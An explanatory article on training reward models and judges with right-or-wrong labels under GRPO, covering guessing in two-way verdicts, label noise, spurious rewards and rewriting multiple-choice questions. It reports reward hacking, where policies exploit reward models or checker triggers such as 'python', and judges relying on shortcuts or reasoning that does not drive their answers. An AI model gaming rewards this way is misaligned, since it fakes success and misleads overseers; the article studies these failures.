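# Training reward models on right-or-wrong labels: guessing, small answer spaces and richer supervision

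## Reward models, judges and training on right-or-wrong labels

A reward model scores or compares the answers of another model. Developers of language models need one because much of what they want from an answer has no automatic test. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't measure how kind a letter of condolence is. People can, but they are too slow and too expensive to read every answer in a training run. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, often adding some from a stronger language model, and train a reward model to reproduce them. They then use its output in place of human ratings.

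Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, notes that the score usually covers the whole answer and not its separate parts. A policy can also exploit flaws in a learned reward, so that its score rises while its answers get no better. This is usually called reward hacking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that in the first version of the training recipe, the policy's ratings peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited its reward model.

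The other common use is best-of-N sampling, which changes no model's weights. A language model writes N answers to one question, the reward model picks the best, and the user receives it. A reward model that can only compare two answers at a time can do this by running a knockout tournament, which takes 31 comparisons in five rounds for 32 candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes such a system with 32 billion parameters. Its picks were correct 77.4% of the time on average across three benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, against 55.8% for an established reward model that returns a single score. The two models also differ in their base model and training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of their designs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists one more use, selecting good answers for later training.

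### Models that score and models that judge

The older design returns a single number. Its builders take a language model and add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a score. They train it on pairs of answers in which a label marks the preferred one, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

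Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The resulting scores come without explanations.

A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads the question and the answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict such as "A is better". The reasons it gives for the verdict are its critique. For example, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that has the judge first classify the question as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning question, the judge solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. In both cases, the last line names A or B.

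Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and answer B is a shorter list with explanations. The finished RM-R1 judge gives accuracy a weight of 40%, marks A down for including symptoms that are not typical of the disease, such as vision loss, and chooses B. A judge trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the preparatory stage that Chen and colleagues recommend, praises A for being comprehensive and clearly organised.

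Judges that write out their reasoning are popular, but it is not settled how much the reasoning improves their verdicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges that reason first with judges that answer at once, built from the same base models and trained on the same data. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while the direct judge scored 90.9%. Over the whole benchmark the reasoning judge's lead was smaller, at 91.2% to 90.4%, because the direct judge did better on chat. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025), judges of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on their verdicts did substantially worse than a plain Bradley–Terry scorer.

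### Comparing two answers and marking one

A pairwise judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. Comparing two answers is often easier than grading one alone, but the verdict can change when the answers swap places. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counters this partly with a reward that depends on the verdicts in both orders.

The alternative is to show the model one solution and ask whether it is right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this task to a 2021 paper on grade-school mathematics, which trained a "verifier" to estimate, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the solution was to end in the correct answer. Every token in a training solution got the same label, based only on the final answer. A solution that reached the right number through two mistakes that cancelled out would therefore be labeled right at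 every token. A judge can do the same task by writing a critique followed by "correct" or "incorrect". Labels for the individual steps of a solution are a separate and more expensive kind of supervision.

In practice, choosing the better of two solutions can be the same task as finding the correct one. For their mathematics data, for example, Whitehouse and colleagues pair a correct solution with one that does not reach the known answer.

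Developers have several ways to turn a judge's pairwise verdict into a numerical reward for training a policy. The usual one, according to *RRC* (2026), is to compare the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and use the judge's probability of preferring the policy's answer as the reward. Beam's developers dropped a similar signal because it gave near-maximal reward even when the two answers barely differed. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that plain A-or-B verdicts worked better than both that signal and separate scores for each answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a third method, which compares the policy's answers with one another and uses the resulting Elo ratings, the system used in chess, as rewards.

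### The outcome reward

A judge needs training of its own, and for that the judge becomes the policy. It reads an example, writes a critique and gives a verdict, and the trainer compares the verdict with a label. The outcome reward is as simple as a reward can be:

reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0

The reward does not depend on the critique, which is convenient because critiques written by people are scarce and labels are plentiful. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 labelled pairs without any human annotation. For ordinary chat requests, they had a language model garble the request and answer the garbled version, which gave them a response they could safely label as worse. The training set for *Reward Reasoning Model* has about 420,000 pairs from several sources, including 80,000 labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 180,000 made largely by sorting answers to checkable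 questions into correct and incorrect.

According to *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first judges were ordinary language models with a suitable prompt, and later ones were trained on examples of good judgments. Then, in 2025, RM-R1, *Reward Reasoning Model* and J1 all treated judging as a reasoning task and trained for it by reinforcement learning, with the correctness of the verdict as the main or only reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the mainstream way to train a generative reward model.

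Training judges on right-or-wrong labels became standard because it raises accuracy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a small judge of 4 billion parameters to compare short stories. Before training, its verdicts agreed with their reference labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning on the verdict raised it to 83.2%. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller gain on RewardBench, where their starting model already scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy to 89.5%, and accuracy reached 91.4% when they also improved the prompt and first trained the judge to imitate reasoning written by stronger models.

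Developers want more from a judge than accuracy on a fixed test. When Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train story-writing policies, the judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate than those that reasoned, but they produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger reference model. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the difference.

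### One training update, step by step

All three 2025 systems are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same question. It then reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average and discourages those whose reward is below it.

Suppose the question comes with two answers, B contains an error, and the label is A. The judge produces four rollouts:

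| Rollout | Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the error in B | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Finds the error in B | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Misses the error, prefers A for its length | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Misses the error, prefers B for its tone | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 3/4 = 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each correct rollout and 0.5625 for the wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The advantage of a rollout is its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

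advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73.

The algorithm needs an advantage for every token, because a language model generates one token at a time and training changes each token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* uses the simplest method, giving every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. Wang and colleagues describe the same method for judges. For each token, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, then adjusts the model to increase the average of these products. A positive advantage therefore raises a token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO keeps the change small by capping how far the ratio can count (20% either way in RM-R1) and by penalizing the model for moving away from the starting model.

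If rollout 3 has a 300-token critique and a 5-token verdict, all 305 tokens get the advantage +0.58. Training then reinforces the sentence that cites A's length as a reason to prefer it as strongly as it reinforces the verdict. If the rollouts are equally long, it also reinforces that sentence as strongly as the sentences in rollouts 1 and 2 that identify the error. (GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a single token weighs less in a longer one.) In rollout 4, training makes any accurate remark in the critique less likely, along with the wrong verdict.

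The size of the reward values makes no difference to the advantages. RM-R1 and *Reward Reasoning Model* use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In the example, that changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.866, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. Raychev and colleagues encountered this in their own code. They had added a bonus for judges that gave the correct verdict in both orders, but it doubled every correct reward within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation removed its effect.

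The share of correct rollouts does matter. With one correct verdict in four, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. With three correct in four, each correct rollout gets only +0.58, a third as much. When all four verdicts are the same, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

### Solution spaces

The same reward of 1 or 0 is widely used to train models to solve mathematics problems, where it has worked very well. Wang and colleagues argue that judging differs from mathematics in its solution space, the set of final answers a task allows.

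The answer to "What is 17 × 23?" could be any whole number, so a model that writes 391 has almost certainly done the multiplication or something equivalent. If the question comes with four options, the solution space shrinks to four, and a model that picks at random succeeds a quarter of the time. A judge asked which of two worked solutions is better has only two possible answers, A and B, so a random pick succeeds half the time. A judge that marks a single solution right or wrong also has only two possible answers.

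A small solution space also makes it easy for a model to score above chance by using a surface cue instead of doing the work. Chen and colleagues found such a cue in about 30% of a popular preference dataset, where the rejected answers consistently contained a stray formatting token and the accepted ones did not. They removed that part before training. A judge that had learned to detect the token could have earned full reward there without assessing either answer. It is hard to see how a similar cue could lead a model to the number 391.

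It is hard to tell from a correct two-way verdict whether the reasoning behind it was sound, as the sickle-cell example shows. Chen and colleagues present the choice of B as a model of good judging, and B may well be the better answer. But vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can block the small blood vessels of the eye, so at least one of the critique's objections to A is doubtful. In training, that critique would have earned a reward of 1, the same as a medically sound one. Over many thousands of examples, sound critiques ought to lead to correct verdicts more often than unsound ones, and the gains in accuracy suggest that judges do learn something from the difference. How much they learn, and when it is worth scoring the critique as well as the verdict, depend on how often judges reach correct verdicts without good reasons.

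## What a two-way label can teach when guesses succeed

A toy model gives a rough idea of what lucky verdicts cost. Suppose that on some question a share s of the judge's rollouts reason soundly and always reach the right verdict. The rest guess at random among k possible answers, so each guess is right with probability 1/k. Then

success rate = s + (1 − s)/k

and guesses make up this share of the rewarded rollouts:

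[(1 − s)/k] / [s + (1 − s)/k]

The table gives the results for s = 0.4. Its last column is the difference in average reward between a sound rollout, which always earns 1, and a guess, which earns 1/k on average.

| Possible answers (k) | Success rate | Guesses among rewarded rollouts | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 43% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.15% | 0.999 |

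With only two possible answers, 43% of the rollouts that training reinforces are guesses. But just as many guesses fail, and training discourages those. With k possible answers, the average reward for sound reasoning exceeds that for guessing by 1 − 1/k. At k = 2 this gap is half as large as in a task with countless possible answers, but it is still positive, so on average training moves probability from guessing to sound reasoning. Real judges do not divide neatly into those that reason and those that guess, so only measurement can show how often their critiques are flawed.

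GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.458 at s = 0.4 and k = 2. Sound rollouts and lucky guesses both get an advantage of +0.65, unlucky guesses get −1.53, and guesses as a whole average −0.44. The gap between sound reasoning and guessing is therefore 1.09, or 53% of the gap at k = 1,000. Weaker judges lose more of the gap, with only 30% left at s = 0.1 compared with 69% at s = 0.9. When sound reasoning is rare, a free-form success gets a large advantage because most other rollouts fail, while a two-way success gets only the same advantage as the many lucky guesses.

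### Questions beyond the judge's ability

If s is zero, no rollout reasons soundly. In a free-form task, all eight attempts will then normally fail, so the question provides no training signal.

With a two-way label, the eight attempts are coin flips. All eight come out the same only 2 times in 256, so 99.2% of groups contain both successes and failures, and GRPO updates the model. No attempt contains sound reasoning to reinforce, so the update is noise. The update is also large, with advantages averaging about 0.93 in size, close to the 1.0 of a group that splits evenly because of real differences in reasoning. These random updates tend to cancel out over many questions, but until they do, they obscure the useful ones.

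Guessing also defeats a sensible safeguard. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a training recipe called DAPO that discards any group of answers to a question whose rewards are all the same. This removes free-form questions that are too hard for the model, but it would almost never remove a two-way question that is too hard, because the guesses would usually include both right and wrong answers.

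Choosing questions by their success rate could make things worse. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates that GRPO with reliable rewards learns fastest from questions that the model gets right about half the time. A two-way question that the judge can only guess at has a success rate of 50%, so it looks ideal by this rule.

### Shortcuts and wrong labels

Random guessing does limited damage because it is right only half the time, but a shortcut can be right more often. Suppose careless rollouts always choose the longer answer, which has the winning label on 70% of questions. Suppose also that a quarter of the labels are wrong, so even perfect reasoning matches the label only 75% of the time. The reward gap between careful and careless rollouts is then 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 gap between perfect reasoning and coin flips when every label is correct.

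A gap that small is hard to learn from. If length predicts the label equally well whether or not the label is correct, careful reasoning alone earns the reward on 22.5% of questions (0.75 × 0.30), and the shortcut alone earns it on 17.5% (0.25 × 0.70). These two groups push the judge in opposite directions, and the other 60% of questions don't push it either way. With one rollout of each kind per question, the net push toward careful reasoning takes about 640 questions to reach two standard errors above zero, compared with four when the alternative is flipping a coin.

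Whether the gap between careful reasoning and a shortcut can reverse depends on which labels are wrong. Random errors hurt both careful reasoning and a good shortcut. If the shortcut picks the truly better answer with probability x, and a share e of the labels is randomly wrong, the gap is (1 − x)(1 − 2e), which stays positive until half the labels are wrong.

Errors that follow the shortcut are more dangerous. Each time a hurried annotator prefers the longer answer when it is worse, careful reasoning loses a reward and the shortcut gains one. With three more such errors per hundred questions, careful reasoning would be rewarded 72% of the time instead of 75%, and the shortcut 73% instead of 70%, so training would favor the shortcut. RM-R1 reports an extreme case, a stray formatting token in its data. A judge that looked for the token would have matched even the mistaken labels.

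### How much information a label carries

Information theory offers another way to measure the problem. If a verdict is right with probability q, learning whether it was right provides at most

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A right-or-wrong label provides, on average, at most 1 bit of information at a 50% success rate, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A critique can run to hundreds of tokens, so one label gives very little feedback per token. The same limit applies to a model that must learn to check every step of a solution from one label.

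Much of this information may not concern the reasoning. In the guessing model with s = 0.4 and k = 2, the reward carries 0.88 bits, but 0.60 of them reflect only the outcomes of coin-flip guesses. That leaves 0.28 bits about whether the rollout reasoned soundly, compared with 0.96 at k = 1,000. In the shortcut example, with the same share of careful rollouts, a reward carries only about 0.002 bits about whether the rollout was careful. About 130 such rewards would be needed to match the information in one from the guessing model.

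### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

A lucky verdict is a kind of measurement error. The trainer would like to reward sound reasoning, and the label is an imperfect test for it. The true positive rate (TPR) of such a test is the share of good outputs that it rewards, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it rewards. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO the direction of learning depends on the difference between them, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index:

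J = TPR − FPR

For p, the share of bad outputs, they derive this equation in the simplest case:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. Bad outputs disappear if J is positive and come to dominate if J is negative. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. The equation also implies that training cannot introduce good outputs that the model never produces, since p does not change when it is exactly 1.

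Rad and colleagues developed their algebra for wrong solutions, but it also applies to unsound reasoning. Sound rollouts all earn the reward, as do 1/k of the guesses, so J equals 1 − 1/k, the same as the reward gap in the toy model. When k = 2, J is 0.5. In the shortcut example, J is 0.05, or −0.01 with the three extra errors.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues randomly flipped some of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The results below are averages over five runs.

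| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J mattered as the theory predicts. The two rows with J = 0.3 are also relevant to judges, because a lucky verdict is a false positive, and here false positives did more harm than false negatives. A possible reason is that GRPO divides by the variation in rewards. Early in training, when most programs are wrong, rewarding 70% of the wrong ones makes rewards vary much more than withholding rewards from 70% of the few correct ones. By the equation, the model with false negatives learns more than twice as fast at first.

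Rad and colleagues conclude from the equation that, as long as J is positive, noise affects only the rate of learning, so training with noisy rewards should eventually reach the same accuracy as training with perfect ones. Their experiment was too short to confirm this, since the noisier runs were still behind when it ended.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, include the penalty that GRPO usually applies for moving away from the starting model, and prove that noisy rewards then lead to strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' own analysis of the penalty, in which the model also settles at a point that depends on J.

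How much the noise lowers accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. For the guessing model with k = 2 and a starting s of 0.4, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula predicts that the share of sound rollouts settles at 75% with a penalty weight of 1, while reliable rewards would bring it close to 100%. With a weight of 0.1, the share ends above 99.9% under either noisy or reliable rewards. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that each update finds the best possible policy, which no real training run does. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, according to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, although part of that loss may come from leaving out GRPO's usual cap on the size of updates.

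A trainer who knows the error rates can correct for them. The standard correction subtracts the false positive rate from the reward and divides the result by J. For coin-flip guesses between two answers, the reward becomes (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so guesses average zero, as in an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so the trainer has to apply it afterwards. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models and, by correcting for them, gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. The correction restores the average size of the learning signal, but it also amplifies the noise and cannot identify which right verdicts were guesses.

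All of this theory treats errors as random, but a model can learn to use a shortcut every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into the checker for a simple task. Learning could slow down, stall or collapse, and neither the overall error rate nor J was a good guide to which would happen. In similar arithmetic experiments by Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker wrongly rewarded answers with the trigger "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, which is somewhat reassuring about random guessing but not about shortcuts that work more reliably.

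### All correct verdicts earn the same reward

Once a judge gives the right verdict every time, the outcome reward provides no further training signal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes this situation for a single prompt. Every policy that produces only valid outputs gets the maximum reward, whether it always writes the same one or varies among all of them.

In Dymetman's example, the starting model has five possible outputs. Three are valid, with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. A policy that always writes the first valid output gets full reward. What Dymetman calls the filtered model also gets full reward. It drops the invalid outputs and keeps the valid ones in their original proportions, so their probabilities become 20%, 44% and 36%.

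When a judge is given a question with the label A, both sound and baseless critiques can end in A. With s = 0.4 and k = 2, sound critiques ending in A start out as 40% of all rollouts, and baseless ones as 30%. After filtering, the model always answers this question correctly, but 57% of its critiques are sound and 43% are baseless.

The positive reward gap, which should drive out baseless critiques, depends on the toy model's assumption that a guesser keeps guessing. If a question comes up repeatedly in training, the judge can learn to write A after a baseless critique, and that critique then earns as much as a sound one. Only verdicts that are still wrong create pressure toward sound reasoning, so the pressure should be strongest on new questions, where the judge has had no chance to memorize the verdict.

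A penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks the tie, but not in favor of good critiques. Dymetman proves that as the penalty becomes very weak, the best possible policy approaches the filtered model, which keeps sound and unsound critiques in their original proportions. Real networks cannot match the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then tends to concentrate their probability on a few valid outputs. In the five-output example, one candidate policy gives valid outputs 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model's proportions. Another gives valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. The second policy scores higher when the penalty is weak enough.

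Rad and colleagues find a similar effect without any penalty. Of the kinds of output that earn the reward, the most common at the start eventually displaces the others. In the toy model with two answers, lucky guesses outnumber sound successes whenever s is below one third. If all the lucky guesses on a question used the same argument, a weak judge could end up repeating it.

### The argument that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning

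Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend the hopeful view that rewarding right answers is enough to improve reasoning. Let c be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

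correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common. The guessing model is the special case where α = 1 and β = 1/k, and the formulas give the same +0.65 and −0.44 as before.

The proof is sound, but it assumes the crucial point, that α > β. Wen and colleagues call this "logical coherence" and justify it by the logical habits that models acquire from huge amounts of text. The assumption is safe when the alternative to careful reasoning is random guessing, but it is false when the alternative is a shortcut that fits the labels better than careful reasoning does. In that case, the same formulas show that incorrect reasoning becomes more common. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce biases that happen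 to give right answers.

They also have experimental evidence from comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. When only the answer had to be correct, the original model caught up if it had enough attempts at each problem. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, even with 1,024 attempts. (Another language model checked the reasoning, with manual checks on some of the hardest problems.) On two easier benchmarks the advantage was less clear, and on one with many physics problems there was none.

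This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning, but under conditions that suit them. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess succeeds once in a thousand. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, which used whole-number answers, the model was getting nearly all the easier training questions right after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer far more easily when a judge has only two possible verdicts.

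A later experiment casts doubt on whether the written reasoning matters to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, favoring tasks with more than two possible answers. To measure how much the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at each point and checked how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether the reasoning was sufficient by itself. They removed the answer from it and asked a second model to work the answer out, once with the question and once without, and counted the reasoning as sufficient if both answers matched.

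Training improved accuracy, but the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for reaching the answer in 17. For example, the model got better at manipulating matrices while its reasoning shrank to vague plans. Dependence and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In tasks where both ended up very low, a model that Yu and colleagues trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.

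These results weaken the case for the assumption behind Wen and colleagues' theorem, but they do not refute the theorem, because neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. If the answer does not depend on the reasoning the model writes before it, sound reasoning is no more likely than unsound reasoning to lead to a right answer, and α − β is zero. Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the problem. One was to have the model imitate a small set of good solutions before reinforcement learning. The other was to add rewards for the two measured properties, which improved both without reducing accuracy.

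### Gains from random rewards

Even when accuracy rises, the labels may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with rewards assigned by coin flip. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

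Coin-flip rewards have a J of zero, so by the theory above, models should learn nothing from them. That was roughly true for other models. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Rad and colleagues' Python model gained only 0.6 points in the run with J = 0.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and those solutions were more often right than the others. After training with random rewards, it did so in more than 90%. The proposed cause is GRPO's cap on how far one update can change a token's probability. A 20% cap lets a token's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but a rare token's only from 1% to 1.2%, which favors whatever the model already tends to do. When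 Shao and colleagues removed the cap, whether the model improved depended on chance.

Others dispute this explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the cap's effect is too small to guide learning, and report that random rewards also improve some Llama models. They suggest that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve memorized answers. A test cited by Gupta and Joshi gives some reason to suspect memorization. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

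In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which memorized benchmark answers cannot explain. They compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training on general text and one from shortly afterwards, early in its training on more specialized material. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the later version generated the rollouts, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the data and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models. Results also varied enormously between runs. When the earlier version generated the rollouts, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs.

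In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Random rewards seem to bring out an ability the model already has, if the prompt points toward it and the run is lucky.

These experiments trained models to solve problems, but a judge also starts with abilities that its first verdicts may not reflect. A rise in its accuracy after training on two-way labels is therefore only weak evidence that it learned from the labels. As a control, Gupta and Joshi recommend repeating the training with random rewards and on more than one family of models.

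## Guessable questions in mathematics training

Developers who train models to solve math problems also encounter small answer spaces, because much of their material comes from exams with multiple-choice questions. Many developers discard these questions or rewrite them without the options.

### Discarding questions that a model can guess

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, took the stricter approach. Kimi k1.5 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers noticed that some difficult problems have simple answers, which a model can reach through wrong reasoning. They therefore excluded all multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from reinforcement learning. (Proofs are presumably on the list because they have no final answer to compare with a label.)

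Kimi Team also tested general questions by asking a model to guess each answer without writing any reasoning. They dropped a question if the model guessed correctly within eight attempts, which they found was enough to remove most of the easily guessed questions.

If each guess is an independent random pick from k possible answers, a question survives the test with probability (1 − 1/k)⁸:

| Possible answers (k) | Chance of surviving eight guesses |
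|---|---|
| 2 (true or false) | 0.4% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The test alone would remove nearly every true-or-false question, but one in ten four-option questions would get through, which is a reason to ban that format outright. The test can also remove open-ended questions, with an even chance of dropping one that the model answers correctly 8.3% of the time without reasoning. Some questions will be removed because the model already knows the answer, but those would have taught it little about reasoning.

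### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

Discarding guessable questions can mean losing a lot of data. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) pooled about 640,000 mathematics problems from existing datasets. Their filters flagged 117,018 as multiple choice, more than 80% of them from Chinese school exams, and about 6,300 as true-or-false or yes-or-no. The team removed all of these, then tried to recover the multiple-choice questions by making them open-ended.

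Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, did the rewriting in four steps:

1. It extracted the key facts, planned how to remove the options and specified the form of the answer, such as a number of cubic centimetres.
2. It wrote the open-ended version.
3. It judged the result. The new question had to make sense without the options, keep all the original information, state clearly what form the answer should take and not limit the solver to a few possible answers.
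4. It checked that nothing was missing from the output of the earlier steps.

One original question asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and offered five options. The new version asks for the same sum "as a single integer".

This process produced 88,983 questions. To check the answers, Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B attempt each question three times and a much smaller Llama model attempt it eight times. They kept a question only if at least one attempt matched the reference answer and the small model failed at least once. That left 48,698 questions, and the filters for duplicates, proofs and other unsuitable material reduced the number to 47,010, or 40% of the multiple-choice questions they had found.

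The third step is a weak check because the model was judging its own rewriting. The attempts at solving the questions are a better check, since a model is unlikely to reach the reference answer if the rewriting has changed the problem. But when every attempt fails, the question may be ambiguous, the reference answer may be wrong, or the problem may be hard. Albalak and colleagues could not tell these cases apart and dropped them all, so they probably lost some good, difficult questions.

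### Does open-ended training work better?

*Big-Math* supplies the questions but does not test whether rewriting them improves training. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of mathematics and general questions, once with multiple-choice questions included and once with all the options removed. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 55.66% with the mixed formats and 56.87% with only open-ended questions.

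That is a small gain, and over half of it comes from the two mathematics benchmarks. One of them, AMC23, has only 40 questions, so a single extra correct answer raises the overall average by 0.36 points. The mathematics questions in the training data were open-ended in both runs, so the experiment tested the format of the general questions and provides little evidence about rewriting mathematics problems. However, the open-ended version also did better on several multiple-choice benchmarks, so the gain did not come only from practising the format of the test.

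*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) made a fuller comparison using four-option medical exam questions. It tested three ways of making the questions open-ended and one that keeps the options but replaces weak wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on five medical benchmarks.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.39% | 48.63% |
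| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Multiple choice with stronger wrong options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Open-ended questions gave Llama another 1.0 to 1.5 points over the original format but did not improve Qwen's results. Stronger wrong options worked best for both models. To find them, Guo and colleagues had a language model propose new wrong options and measured how often the model in training chose each one. Over seven rounds, they replaced options it rarely chose with ones it chose more often. This method risks adding a "wrong" option that is actually right. In a sample of 5,000 questions, a check for equivalent answers found at least one such option in 4.4% of them, for example "thiamine" as an alternative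 to "vitamin B1".

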